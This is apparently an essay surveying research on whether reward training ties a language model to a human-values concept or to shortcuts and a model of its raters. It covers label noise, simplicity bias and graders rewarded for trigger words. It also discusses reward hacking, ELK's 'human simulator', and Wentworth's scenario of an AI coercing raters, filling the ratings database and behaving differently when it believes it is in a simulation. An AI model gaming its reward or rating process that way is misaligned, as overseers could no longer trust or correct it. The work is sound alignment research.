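Youden's index (J) reveals the problem only when it is calculated for the discordant cases alone. If good and bad replies are equally common, J across all cases is 0.8 for the random errors and 0.88 for the patterned ones, so the patterned labels look better. But among the discordant cases, the patterned errors give a J of 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, and a negative J means training pushes the model in the wrong direction. These cases also determine which feature the model ends up using. The rarer they are, the fewer wrong labels it takes to cause this. If only 1% of cases were discordant,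 wrong labels on 0.6% of the data would be enough.

### From correctness to values

Maths and coding tasks test correctness, not values. An experimenter can flip exactly 40% of the grades on maths problems because the problems have an answer key. There is no answer key for whether a reply to the best man was good for him, so nobody can measure FP and FN for values without first deciding which replies are good. The experiments also measured the models' abilities, not their motivations. A higher score on MATH-500 doesn't show whether a model cares about being right, and a model trained on noisy preference labels could likewise become more pleasant without its motivation attaching to its concept of human values.

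The algebra carries over because it requires only that replies can be divided into good and bad, and that errors depend on nothing else about the reply. The finding that patterned errors do more harm than random ones probably carries over too, since it follows from how the updates work. The percentages of noise at which training still worked almost certainly don't carry over.

In one experiment closer to human preferences, Lv and colleagues used HelpSteer3, a set of open-ended questions on which several annotators had compared two answers for helpfulness. They trained reward models, which are programs that predict such judgements, to different levels of accuracy, measured by agreement with the annotators. They then used each one to train Qwen2.5-7B. A reward model that was 75% accurate did almost as well as one that was 85% accurate, with a net win rate only 4 points lower. One that was 65%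 accurate did much worse, with a net win rate 25 points below the best. They note that training was less robust to errors here than on maths. The less accurate reward models also gave scores that were closer together, so accuracy may not be the only cause. Because accuracy was measured against the annotators' judgements, these results don't show whether those judgements reflected what people value.

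A grader can also apply the wrong standard accurately. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a strong AI judge graded a model's replies during training against a written list of criteria. Other judges, which had not seen the list, preferred the answers the model gave before training on 78.4% of prompts. Reducing the first judge's errors would not have helped, because the criteria left out something that mattered.

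### Raters who hold different values

Careful raters often disagree. One may think a friend should give the best man honest criticism, while another thinks the morning of the wedding is too late for it. Both are applying their values correctly. Treating the minority's grades as errors assumes that there is one right answer and that the majority has found it.

People probably agree more easily about correctness than about helpfulness. When Zhu and Kang corrected their 372 database answers, one person proposed each correction and another checked it, and they had only two conflicts. In the helpfulness experiment by Lv and colleagues, human evaluators reached "moderate to substantial" agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, and "moderate to substantial" usually means between 0.4 and 0.8. With two equally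 common options, a kappa of 0.6 would mean that two raters agree 80% of the time.

If two raters agree 80% of the time, that rate alone can't show why they disagree the other 20%. Suppose all raters share the same values but each makes a random mistake in 11% of cases. Any two will agree about 80% of the time. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 11% of raters hold the opposite view on every question. Two raters picked at random will again agree about 80% of the time. Asking the same raters the same questions again would help distinguish these explanations, because careless mistakes tend to change on a second attempt and considered views mostly don't.

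Adding raters fixes the problem only if the disagreement comes from independent mistakes. In that case, a majority vote of three raters reduces the error rate from 11% to about 3.5%, and larger panels reduce it further. If the disagreement comes from different values, a larger panel only outvotes the minority more reliably. Larger panels also do little to correct mistakes that raters share. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

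Combining the grades can even produce a target that matches nobody's values. Suppose three raters grade advice about wedding speeches, job references and medical news. Each prefers tact in a different one of these settings and frankness in the other two, so two of the three raters favour frankness in every setting. A majority vote then rewards a model for being frank everywhere, which all three raters would consider wrong. The value concept could represent each rater's view accurately and still predict the combined labels less well than the crude rule "always be frank".

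Training on the individual grades has much the same effect. If two-thirds of the grades favour frankness in each setting, then for frank replies FP and FN are both one third and J is one third. Since J is positive, the equations of Rad and colleagues predict that tactful replies will become steadily rarer until they almost disappear. A reward model trained on the same grades could capture the raters' two-to-one split, but training a model to maximise reward does nothing to preserve that split in its replies. A penalty for moving away from the starting model would preserve some of it.

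Disagreement between raters is less harmful when the model can tell whose values apply. If the model can infer from each conversation which rater will grade its response, or what kind of advice the person wants, it can respond to different people differently, and a detailed concept of what people value would help it do so. Otherwise, the labels reward a single compromise between the raters' preferences.

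The two-feature example has the same ambiguity. The raters who favoured encouragement in 60% of discordant cases may have been misled by a pleasant tone, in which case training has attached the model's choices to a rival of the value concept. Or they may believe that kindness on a wedding day matters more than candour, in which case the feature labelled as the rival is part of what they value. The labels and the resulting updates are the same either way, so whether the 6% counts as error depends on whose values the model is supposed to learn.

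## Simpler features that predict reward as well as the concept does

Even when every label is correct, a model can learn to rely on another feature instead of the value concept if the two always agree, as the two-feature example showed. If every reply that serves people's values also has a warm tone, the grades don't determine whether the model learns to be warm or to use the concept. That depends on how gradient descent treats features that predict equally well.

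### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Researchers first proposed it to explain why networks large enough to memorise random labels still learn rules that work on new data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that the same tendency can make a network ignore useful information.

They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy the feature allows. If positive examples lie on one side of zero and negative ones on the other, one piece is enough. If positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four. They then built datasets with one simple feature and many banded ones, in which each feature predicted the label perfectly on its own.

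To find out which features a trained network used, the experimenters shuffled a feature's values across the examples so that it no longer carried any information about the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all the banded features changed neither their answers nor their confidence, even in a test with 249 banded features and one simple one. The networks could learn the banded features, because they did so when the experimenters removed the simple one.

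The same thing happened with images. The experimenters joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of vehicles, so that a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers trained on the joined pictures relied only on the digits and reached 100% accuracy. When one of them was trained on the vehicles alone, it told them apart 95.4% of the time.

In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time and each banded feature predicted it 100% of the time. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and got about 5% of new examples wrong. An extensive search over training settings didn't fix this.

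This result is a problem for the idea that discordant cases eventually strengthen the value concept, as they did in the earlier two-feature example. The simple feature pointed to the wrong label in about one example in twenty, and the networks still didn't switch to the better feature. Their accuracy on the training data was between 98% and 99.9%, so they got most of the discordant training examples right, but not the new ones. They had apparently memorised the training examples, and a memorised example leaves almost no error to strengthen a better feature. Memorisation may matter less in reward training, where the model writes new replies each time, but developers can't assume that a few discordant cases will be enough to strengthen the value concept.

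Shah and colleagues designed their data to make the effect visible and only conjectured that it holds more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They proposed a definition and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are far smaller than language models.

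### Gradient starvation

One explanation for such results is gradient starvation, in which a network learns one feature early and this removes the error that would have trained it to use another. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which considers a class where every example contains one feature but only some contain a second. Once the network detects the common feature, it learns the rarer one much more slowly.

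In the two-feature example, if one quickly learned feature contributes 9 to the score, the probability of the wrong answer falls from 0.5 to about 0.0001. Each training example then strengthens every other feature about 4,000 times less than it did at the start.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned this into a precise definition. Each feature has a strength s, which depends on the data and the network's starting state. The trained network also has a response z* to each feature, which measures how much its output reflects that feature. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

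dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

Making feature 1 stronger leaves the trained network with a weaker response to feature 2, even though feature 2 hasn't changed. The theorem holds when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and the features are slightly coupled, meaning that they help to classify some of the same examples. The proof assumes an extremely wide network whose internal features barely change during training. Language models don't fit that description well, so the theorem supports the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is in them.

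In a small demonstration, researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points. When the crescents overlapped slightly in the horizontal direction, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and vertical positions. When the researchers moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods for preventing overfitting did not restore the curved boundary. After the move, the horizontal position alone was enough to classify every point correctly, so the network had no examples left from which to learn to use the vertical position as well.

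A network can do badly on cases where a simpler feature gives the wrong answer, even when its training data includes a few of them. In one test, a network had to classify celebrities' hair in photographs as blond or dark. Hair colour was correlated with gender in the training photographs, and only 0.85% of them showed blond men. After standard training, the network was right 94.6% of the time on average but only 40.4% of the time on blond men, the group it handled worst.

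Pezeshki and colleagues then tried a remedy they call spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with one on large output scores. This stops the network from becoming so confident that the error disappears. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 83.2%, and average accuracy fell by about three points.

They also used coloured handwritten digits, where the colour mostly matched the label in training and mostly contradicted it in the test. Standard training scored 23.7% on the test and spectral decoupling scored 68.4%. A quarter of the labels in this dataset were deliberately wrong, so in training the colour predicted the label better than the digit's shape did. They also used the test data to choose the settings. So a remedy exists, but a developer who didn't know about the colour feature might not find the right settings. On images that contained only colour, both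 networks still followed the colour, which suggests that spectral decoupling let the network learn the shape as well but didn't stop it using colour.

Their paper discusses a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network could get a perfect score by learning to play chess or by following the arrows. Following the arrows would do no harm in itself, but it would leave the network with no error from which to learn chess. A warm tone could have the same effect in training on personal advice.

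### Predictive features and available features

Two features can predict the label equally well but differ in how easily a network picks them up. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates these properties. A feature's predictivity is the probability that it points to the correct label. Its availability covers the factors that make a network more likely to use it than the statistics alone would justify.

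They generated data from two hidden features, a core feature and a shortcut. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its signal by a larger number or buried the core feature under extra layers of transformation. They then measured shortcut bias as

bias = reliance of the trained network on the shortcut − reliance of the best possible classifier on it

The subtraction matters because even the best classifier relies somewhat on the shortcut when the shortcut and the core feature are correlated. Each classifier's reliance on the shortcut is measured relative to its use of the core feature.

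When both features were 90% predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. If the shortcut was available enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. For example, they showed a clear bias towards a shortcut that was 85% predictive and 64 times as strong. A standard image network was also tested on images of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape carried one of the features. It relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was less predictive.

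The bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models had little of it, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues also proved, using several approximations, that very wide two-layer networks have the bias when they are nonlinear but not when they are linear. The earlier two-feature example was linear, so it may understate the problem. In that example, the initial preference for the rival faded as long as there were discordant cases and enough training. A deep nonlinear network may keep more of its initial preference.

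Availability is also harder to measure than this separation suggests. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability increased with its correlation to the true label, so the two tend to rise together in practice. The paper's measure could also miss a shortcut that the network learned after another one. Similarly, a developer who checks that a model isn't just following tone could miss that it follows length or agreement with the user.

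### Features a network has but doesn't use

A network that relies on a shortcut may still represent the right feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on image classifiers that relied heavily on backgrounds. In one dataset, most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. They retrained only the last layer, which combines the network's features into a decision, on a small set of images in which the background no longer predicted the bird. The networks then classified birds in unusual settings about as well as networks trained with much more complicated methods. The earlier layers must already have represented most of the information about the birds, which the last layer had weighted wrongly.

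This is the image-classifier equivalent of a model whose value concept isn't linked to its choices. It suggests that forming the link might take little further training, at least when the concept is easy to read out. But the retraining worked because the experimenters had identified the rival feature and collected examples in which it failed. A developer would need replies that are warm but don't serve the person's interests, or that serve them without warmth, with labels that correctly favour the person's interests.

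The standard example from reinforcement learning comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same rewards in training, so the rewards did not favour the goal the designers intended.

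CoinRun shows that an agent trained with correct rewards can become competent without learning the intended goal. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the agent had no concept of a coin before training. Wentworth's argument depends on the model already having the relevant concept.

### Rewarded triggers in language models

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested rival predictors of reward by building them into the grader. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers. In some runs, the grader also approved any reply that contained a particular word, even if the answer was wrong. That word then predicted reward perfectly, while a correct answer was only one of two ways to earn it.

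The table gives accuracy on 500 new questions, averaged over 16 replies to each.

| Error in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approves half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Approves answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approves any reply containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
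| Approves any reply containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random grading errors and rejections of one format did limited damage, but approving wrong answers that the models could learn to produce did much more. When the grader accepted near misses, it was approving almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly every reply then earned the same reward, which left the models little to learn from. This resembles gradient starvation, because the models' success with near misses removed the signal that would have taught them exact arithmetic.

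The two words had different effects because each came with its own style of answering. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start and then mostly reasoned correctly. With "python", they wrote something that looked like a computer program and followed it with an invented output. The untrained Qwen model got at least one of 16 attempts right on 86.2% of questions. After the "python" training this fell to 4.0%, so reward training had almost eliminated from the model's behaviour an ability it already had.

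Egashira and colleagues explain these outcomes by the trigger's initial frequency and its conditional advantage. The conditional advantage is the average advantage that replies containing the trigger would earn under correct grading:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over replies y that contain trigger t

A positive value means replies with the trigger tend to be better than the alternatives. To test this, researchers trained OLMo separately on each of many three-word phrases. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern.

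| Rewarded phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

The phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with good answers and caused accuracy to plateau. A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse because the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. The rarer phrase with a negative conditional advantage did almost no damage because the model learned to answer correctly before the phrase could spread.

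Gupta and Joshi summarise the finding by saying that the drop in accuracy follows the conditional advantage times the initial frequency. This product is the covariance between the trigger and the correct advantage, which in the simplified model of gradient descent determines how fast correct grading would strengthen or weaken the trigger. But the order of harm in these four cases doesn't match the order of the products. "Let me verify" did the least harm, although its product lies between the product for the phrase that caused collapse and those for the two that caused plateaus. Egashira and colleagues name the two factors separately, which fits their results better.

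How reliably a trigger earns reward also matters. When "python" earned the reward only 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse, started to recover after about 100 steps and ended somewhat below its usual level. At 50%, the models no longer exploited the word and learned almost normally. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but conditional advantage depends only on correct grades, so changing how often the trigger earns reward can't change it. A simpler explanation is that honest answers soon earned more reward than the trigger did. Even before training, Qwen got 53.3% of questions right when the experimenters made its sampling less random.

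This is mildly encouraging for alignment by default. A habit such as flattery wouldn't become a model's main strategy if replies guided by the value concept earned high grades more often and the model could already produce enough of them. The danger is greatest when the habit is common at the start of training and almost always earns high grades.

A grader's overall error rate is a poor guide to these problems. Egashira and colleagues compared a grader that approved answers slightly above or below the correct number with one that approved them on only one side. The one-sided grader made fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse models, apparently because it kept pushing their answers in the same direction. Youden's index, the accuracy measure discussed above, misses this effect because it assumes that a grader's errors don't depend on what the model writes.

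These errors were artificial, and each run usually contained only one. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) distinguishes artificial errors from those that come with a real set of software tests, and studies the second kind. The evidence from real graders is mixed. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that was easily fooled by the opening phrases of an argument. After a model was trained against it, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another case they describe, incomplete software tests inflated the model's reward but did not affect its accuracy on separate problems. An error in the grader does serious harm only if the model finds it and exploiting it displaces useful behaviour.

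### Values and style

Arithmetic has correct answers, so these experiments can't show whether a language model will learn a value or a feature that goes along with it. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly. In one example, a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, all of whom happen to be family medicine specialists. An assistant could conclude either that the patient values having a say in their care or that they prefer family doctors.

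Each test began with 5, 20 or 40 examples of a user's choices between two AI tools. The user always chose the tool with a particular value and style, such as avoiding harm and formal language, over a tool with a different value and style, such as justice and informal language. The model then had to predict the user's choice between two new tools with the styles swapped, so that one had the preferred value and the other had the preferred style.

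Across nine models, the predictions followed the value only 30% of the time. Individual models ranged from 23% to 40%, all below the 50% expected from guessing. More examples made almost no difference. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the figure to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The written reasoning often mentioned the style, which may have drawn more attention to it.

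The models could recognise the values. When the experimenters told them which values the options embodied, they matched values to options with high accuracy. They seem to have had trouble inferring from the examples that the value was what mattered. In the terms of Hermann and colleagues, the value was as predictive as the style but less available.

It's unclear how much this applies to training. The models learned from examples in their prompts, so their weights didn't change during the test. They were also predicting someone else's choices, and a model could predict that a user likes formal language without caring about formality itself. The models, which included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3, are also several generations old.

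The test has no single correct answer either, since a user who has chosen formal language forty times may really care about formal language. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the value-based prediction isn't always the reasonable one, and they suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw scores. In one of their checks, human participants predicted the value-based option in 91% of trials, but the experimenters had told them which value the user preferred. The models' low score with explicit instructions is harder to dismiss, because the instructions removed most of the ambiguity about what the models were supposed to do.

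Evidence from gradient training looks better for the intended values. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a reward model before and after its developers trained it on 160,800 pairs of replies. A person had chosen the better reply in each pair. A separate language model labelled the texts for 19 features. The data was meant to teach two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. The others, including eloquence and a positive tone, were unintended.

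They then estimated how much each feature added to a text's reward when the other features stayed the same. Before this training, harmless texts scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones. Afterwards they scored 2.09 points higher, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The added reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. So harmlessness, the intended feature, came to raise reward more than eloquence, the unintended one, but a model trained with this reward model would still get some reward for eloquence alone.

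The reward model disagreed with the human choice in 26% of pairs, and rewriting texts in a more positive tone often made the disagreement worse. Some of the disagreement probably came from the human labels. The separate language model agreed with people on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with them both before and after training, compared with 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with them both times. The method also relies on that language model to judge which texts are harmless. And because the method measures correlations, the reward model could be responding to something that usually accompanies harmlessness, such as the wording of a polite refusal.

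### Whether pretraining makes the concept easy to use

The best reply to this argument is that pretraining changes which features are simple. If a pretrained model already represents what people value as a single direction in its activations, using that concept may be no harder than using tone. Hermann and colleagues describe earlier work in which networks usually favoured whichever of two equally predictive features was easier to read out before training. Pretraining could give the concept of human values that advantage.

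Two studies of language models support the reply. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, found that a feature's influence after fine-tuning depended on how easily it could be extracted after pretraining and on how strongly the fine-tuning data supported it. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, fine-tuned models on tasks where a grammatical feature and a superficial one, such as the presence of a certain word, predicted the label equally well. Models represented the grammatical features after little pretraining but needed far more to rely on them over the superficial ones. A model pretrained on about 30 billion words relied on the grammatical features with some regularity.

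This is evidence that more pretraining can shift a model towards abstract features, and current models learn from far more text than that. It also shows that a model can have a concept without preferring it, and that the preference can develop much later. Grammar might be a favourable case, because predicting text requires a model to use grammar constantly.

The Deep Value Benchmark doesn't show the same benefit from scale. In three of its five comparisons between a larger and a smaller model from the same family, the smaller one followed abstract values over style more often, and the differences were modest. The models were learning from prompts, however, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit of scale in fine-tuning.

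Earlier training can also make simpler features easier for a model to use. Egashira and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model that had already learned to follow instructions. It never wrote "python", so rewarding that word did nothing. But rewarding "Certainly" kept its accuracy well below the other models' level. Rewarding near misses made the model collapse at all but the strictest threshold, probably because it could already produce answers that were nearly right. Human feedback might create a similar problem if a model can already write advice that sounds caring, since that advice would earn reward even if it wasn't good.

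The results for the reward model fit the reply best. Harmlessness is an abstract feature, and it gained influence under ordinary gradient training on real human choices. In many of those choices, the more eloquent text was presumably also the more harmful one, so the labels could separate harmlessness from eloquence. Lovering and colleagues would predict this result, since both the pretrained features and the evidence in the data favoured harmlessness. Some fine-tuning experiments in which models learn broad concepts rather than narrow rules also support the reply.

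So simplicity bias doesn't rule out the value concept. A pretrained model can probably use the concept about as easily as many cruder features, so even a modest number of cases where they disagree may be enough for training to favour the concept. But pretraining makes every common pattern in human writing easier to use, including flattery, politeness and the appearance of concern. It also makes it easier for the model to use its prediction of what a rater will approve of, and a preference for simple or familiar features gives no reason to expect training to favour the value concept over that prediction.

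## Whether labels can point to values without revealing how they were made

A warm tone competes with the value concept because it is easy to use, while a model's prediction of what raters will approve competes because it fits the labels better. Alignment by default requires that the model not gain by using this prediction, and in *Alignment By Default* Wentworth suggested that noise in the labels could prevent it from doing so. The labels would have to be accurate enough that a model scores well by using its value concept, but noisy enough that it can't do better by modelling how people produced them. He called the range between these limits a window and wrote that it "may not even exist".

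He expected most training objectives to miss the window, because even a little data would distinguish them from what people value. Developers might still reach it by trial and error if they keep the systems that seem to do what people want. But trial and error cannot detect a system that has only learned to appear to do what people want.

### A better predictor of the labels than values

If raters approve of praise whenever a writer sounds nervous, an AI can predict those grades using its concept of what raters approve of, but often not using its concept of human values.

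A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that a model good enough at prediction to have a concept of human values would also have concepts of what people say about values, probably one for each of several groups. Labels based on what people say would match those concepts better than they match the concept of values, and the more such concepts the model has, the more likely one of them is to match best. Wentworth agreed and said his estimate of 10–20% for this step basically came from this argument. Someone in the same discussion suggested temporarily removing the concepts of what people say, which might be easier to find than the concept of values, but didn't expect this to work.

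*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023) discusses a similar argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment. He wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best explanation of their answers therefore predicts the errors too. He considers this a fact about the environment, so a better learner would only find that explanation sooner.

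Wentworth pointed out that this doesn't show what a trained AI will pursue. Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens if an AI maximises ratings, and whether training on ratings produces such an AI is a separate question. Wentworth thought it probably would. He expected an AI to form a roughly human concept of happiness without any labels, but to end up pursuing its concept of the rating process, because that earns more reward wherever the two differ.

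Concepts of the rating process that differ only slightly in training could lead to very different behaviour afterwards. If the AI's concept refers to the actual raters, the AI might force them to press the approval button. If it refers to the software that records the ratings, the AI might fill the database with approvals. Tyre objected that trainers would penalise such behaviour in simulations. Wentworth replied that an AI that understood it was in a simulation would leave the simulated raters alone, because the real raters would otherwise mark it down. Training would then reinforce the AI's concern with real ratings.

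Tyre also described the window in terms of generalisation. An AI that learns that stabbing and shooting people are bad has to generalise to something like "violating people's bodies is bad", or it will do harm in ways nobody trained against. But if it generalises as far as "whatever the raters mark down is bad", the rule no longer protects against such harm. He thought the AI might learn the simpler moral rule early in training, before it had a detailed model of the raters. That is less plausible for a language model, which has already learned a good deal about raters in pretraining.

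### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a version of the problem about facts instead of values. In its example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Its developers add a component, the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", and train it on answers from people who have watched the video.

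They hope to get a direct translator, a reporter that converts what the AI knows into human terms. They might instead get a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the same video. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is still there. The two reporters give the same answers when people label the training examples correctly. When people make a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and gets a lower loss than the direct translator.

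Perfect labels would therefore fit human values and the labeling process equally well. Wentworth similarly concluded that even omniscient raters' grades would leave open whether the AI came to want happy people or ratings that indicate happy people. A preference for simplicity might decide between the two, but it could favor the wrong one. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a random seed to choose among stories a person would find plausible.

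Better-informed labels don't clearly help either. Christiano and colleagues imagined having one person secretly operate the vault, try to fool the others and then label what really happened. These labels would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter could still fit them by simulating a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would miss tricks that no person could understand.

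### What moves the window

A simple calculation shows how the window depends on the training conditions. Suppose a learner prefers whichever rule gives the shortest total description of the labels. This description includes the bits needed to pick out the rule, given the concepts the learner already has, and the bits needed to record where the rule doesn't match the labels. Gradient descent doesn't literally do this, but the calculation captures the trade-off between simplicity and fit.

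Let the value concept take 100 more bits to pick out than a crude habit of encouragement, and let a model of the raters take 1,000 more bits than the value concept. The habit contradicts the raters' intended grades in 20% of cases, the value concept contradicts them in 5%, and the rater model never does. Some share r of the grades then flips at random. A rule that contradicts a share d of the intended grades is wrong about a share e of the final ones, where

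e = d + r − 2dr

Recording its mistakes takes H(e) = −e·log₂(e) − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e) bits per label. The value concept overtakes the habit once its better fit has saved 100 bits, and the rater model overtakes the value concept once its better fit has saved another 1,000 bits.

| Random errors | Labels before the value concept leads | Labels before the rater model leads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 230 | 3,500 |
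| 20% | 790 | 17,800 |
| 40% | 7,600 | 180,000 |

The window is the range between the last two columns. With 20% random errors, 10,000 labels fall inside it, so training favours the value concept, but 100,000 labels are past it and favour the rater model. Enough labels will always favour the rater model as long as the raters make any errors that the model can predict.

Noise helps less than Wentworth's argument suggests, because it delays the value concept almost as much as the rater model. The upper limit is about 15 times the lower one without noise and about 24 times with 40% noise. A developer who collects more labels to make up for the noise loses most of the benefit.

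Removing label errors can narrow or widen the window, depending on the type of error. Removing the random errors lowers the upper limit from 17,800 labels to 3,500, so if a developer corrected the careless mistakes in the same 10,000 labels, training would favor the rater model instead of the value concept. Reducing systematic errors from 5% to 1%, with random errors at 20%, raises the upper limit to about 84,000 labels. With no systematic errors, there is no upper limit, and in this example training favors the value concept because it is simpler.

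More capable models probably narrow the range of label counts over which the value concept leads. A model that predicts people better may already have a detailed concept of the raters, so picking out the rater model would take fewer extra bits. If it takes 20 extra bits instead of 1,000, the value concept never leads with 20% random errors. The commenter's point about numbers matters here, because choosing one of 64 ready-made concepts takes only six bits. If one of them matched the raters exactly and, apart from those six bits, was as easy to pick out as the value concept, it would overtake the value concept after about 110 labels.

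Greater capability might make the value concept easier to pick out too, which would lower the other end of the window. But it also lets a model predict more of the raters' errors. If a mistake depends on a subtle feature of a reply, it is effectively noise to a model that can't detect the feature, while a model that can detect it can learn the mistake as a systematic error.

### Getting by with fewer labels

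The best defence of Wentworth's argument is that the window may start at a small number of labels. By the learning-theory argument described earlier, a model needs far fewer labels to pick out a concept it already has than to learn a new one. If a few hundred are enough, a developer could stop long before the model learns the raters' mistakes.

The commenter who made that argument warned that the learner still needs some labels and some assumption about how they relate to what people value, and that this assumption can be wrong. Pretraining also does little to rule out hypotheses that fit everything observed so far but generalise disastrously.

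Christiano and colleagues applied similar reasoning to mistakes in the labels. If a learner needs only 10,000 examples to find the direct translator, it can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000, and if it needs fewer examples, it can tolerate a higher rate. They thought developers might get the error rate that low by penalising an answer only when a person is confident that it is worse than an alternative, and by training another AI to point out how the person might be mistaken. But they cautioned that methods for learning from less data might favour the human simulator. These measures are special alignment methods, so an AI that needed them wouldn't be aligned by default.

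### Weak models as raters

Experiments in which a weak model replaces the human rater come closest to measuring the window. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and trained larger models, up to GPT-4, on those labels. The small models' mistakes followed patterns because they came from a lack of ability. A larger model that learned to predict its supervisor would copy those mistakes, while one that used its own concept of the task might not.

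They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is a score measured against correct labels, and the ceiling is the score of the same large model after training on correct labels. A PGR of zero means the student did no better than its supervisor.

On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. Recovery was usually about 10% when the task was to predict which of several ChatGPT replies people preferred. That task is the closest to human values, but its "correct" labels were people's choices, so a student that recovered the whole gap would have become a better predictor of raters, which is the alternative to human values at issue here.

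The students did copy errors, agreeing with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. We would expect this from the window, since each step brought new labels and the later ones taught the student more about its supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment raised recovery by about 5 percentage points on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks, but the experimenters needed correct labels to find that moment. They expected unlimited data to produce perfect imitation.

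Other results were more encouraging. On the language tasks, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. An extra training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Training on weak labels also made the right answers easier to read from the student's activations, raising the accuracy of a linear probe fitted with correct labels from 72% to 78%.

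Later theory mostly attributes the gains to limits on how closely the student can fit its supervisor's answers. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier work in which students do better when they can't fit the supervisor's mistakes, and gain more the further they depart from its answers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, stronger regularisation (penalties that keep a model simple) and early stopping as the usual explanations, and also examines the number of weak labels. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses a model in which a student that stops training in time learns the parts of its supervisor's answers that are no more complex than the true pattern, and barely learns the rest. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*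 (2025), which includes experiments on language models, also advises against training for too long. Developers who train harder on more labels would weaken several of these limits.

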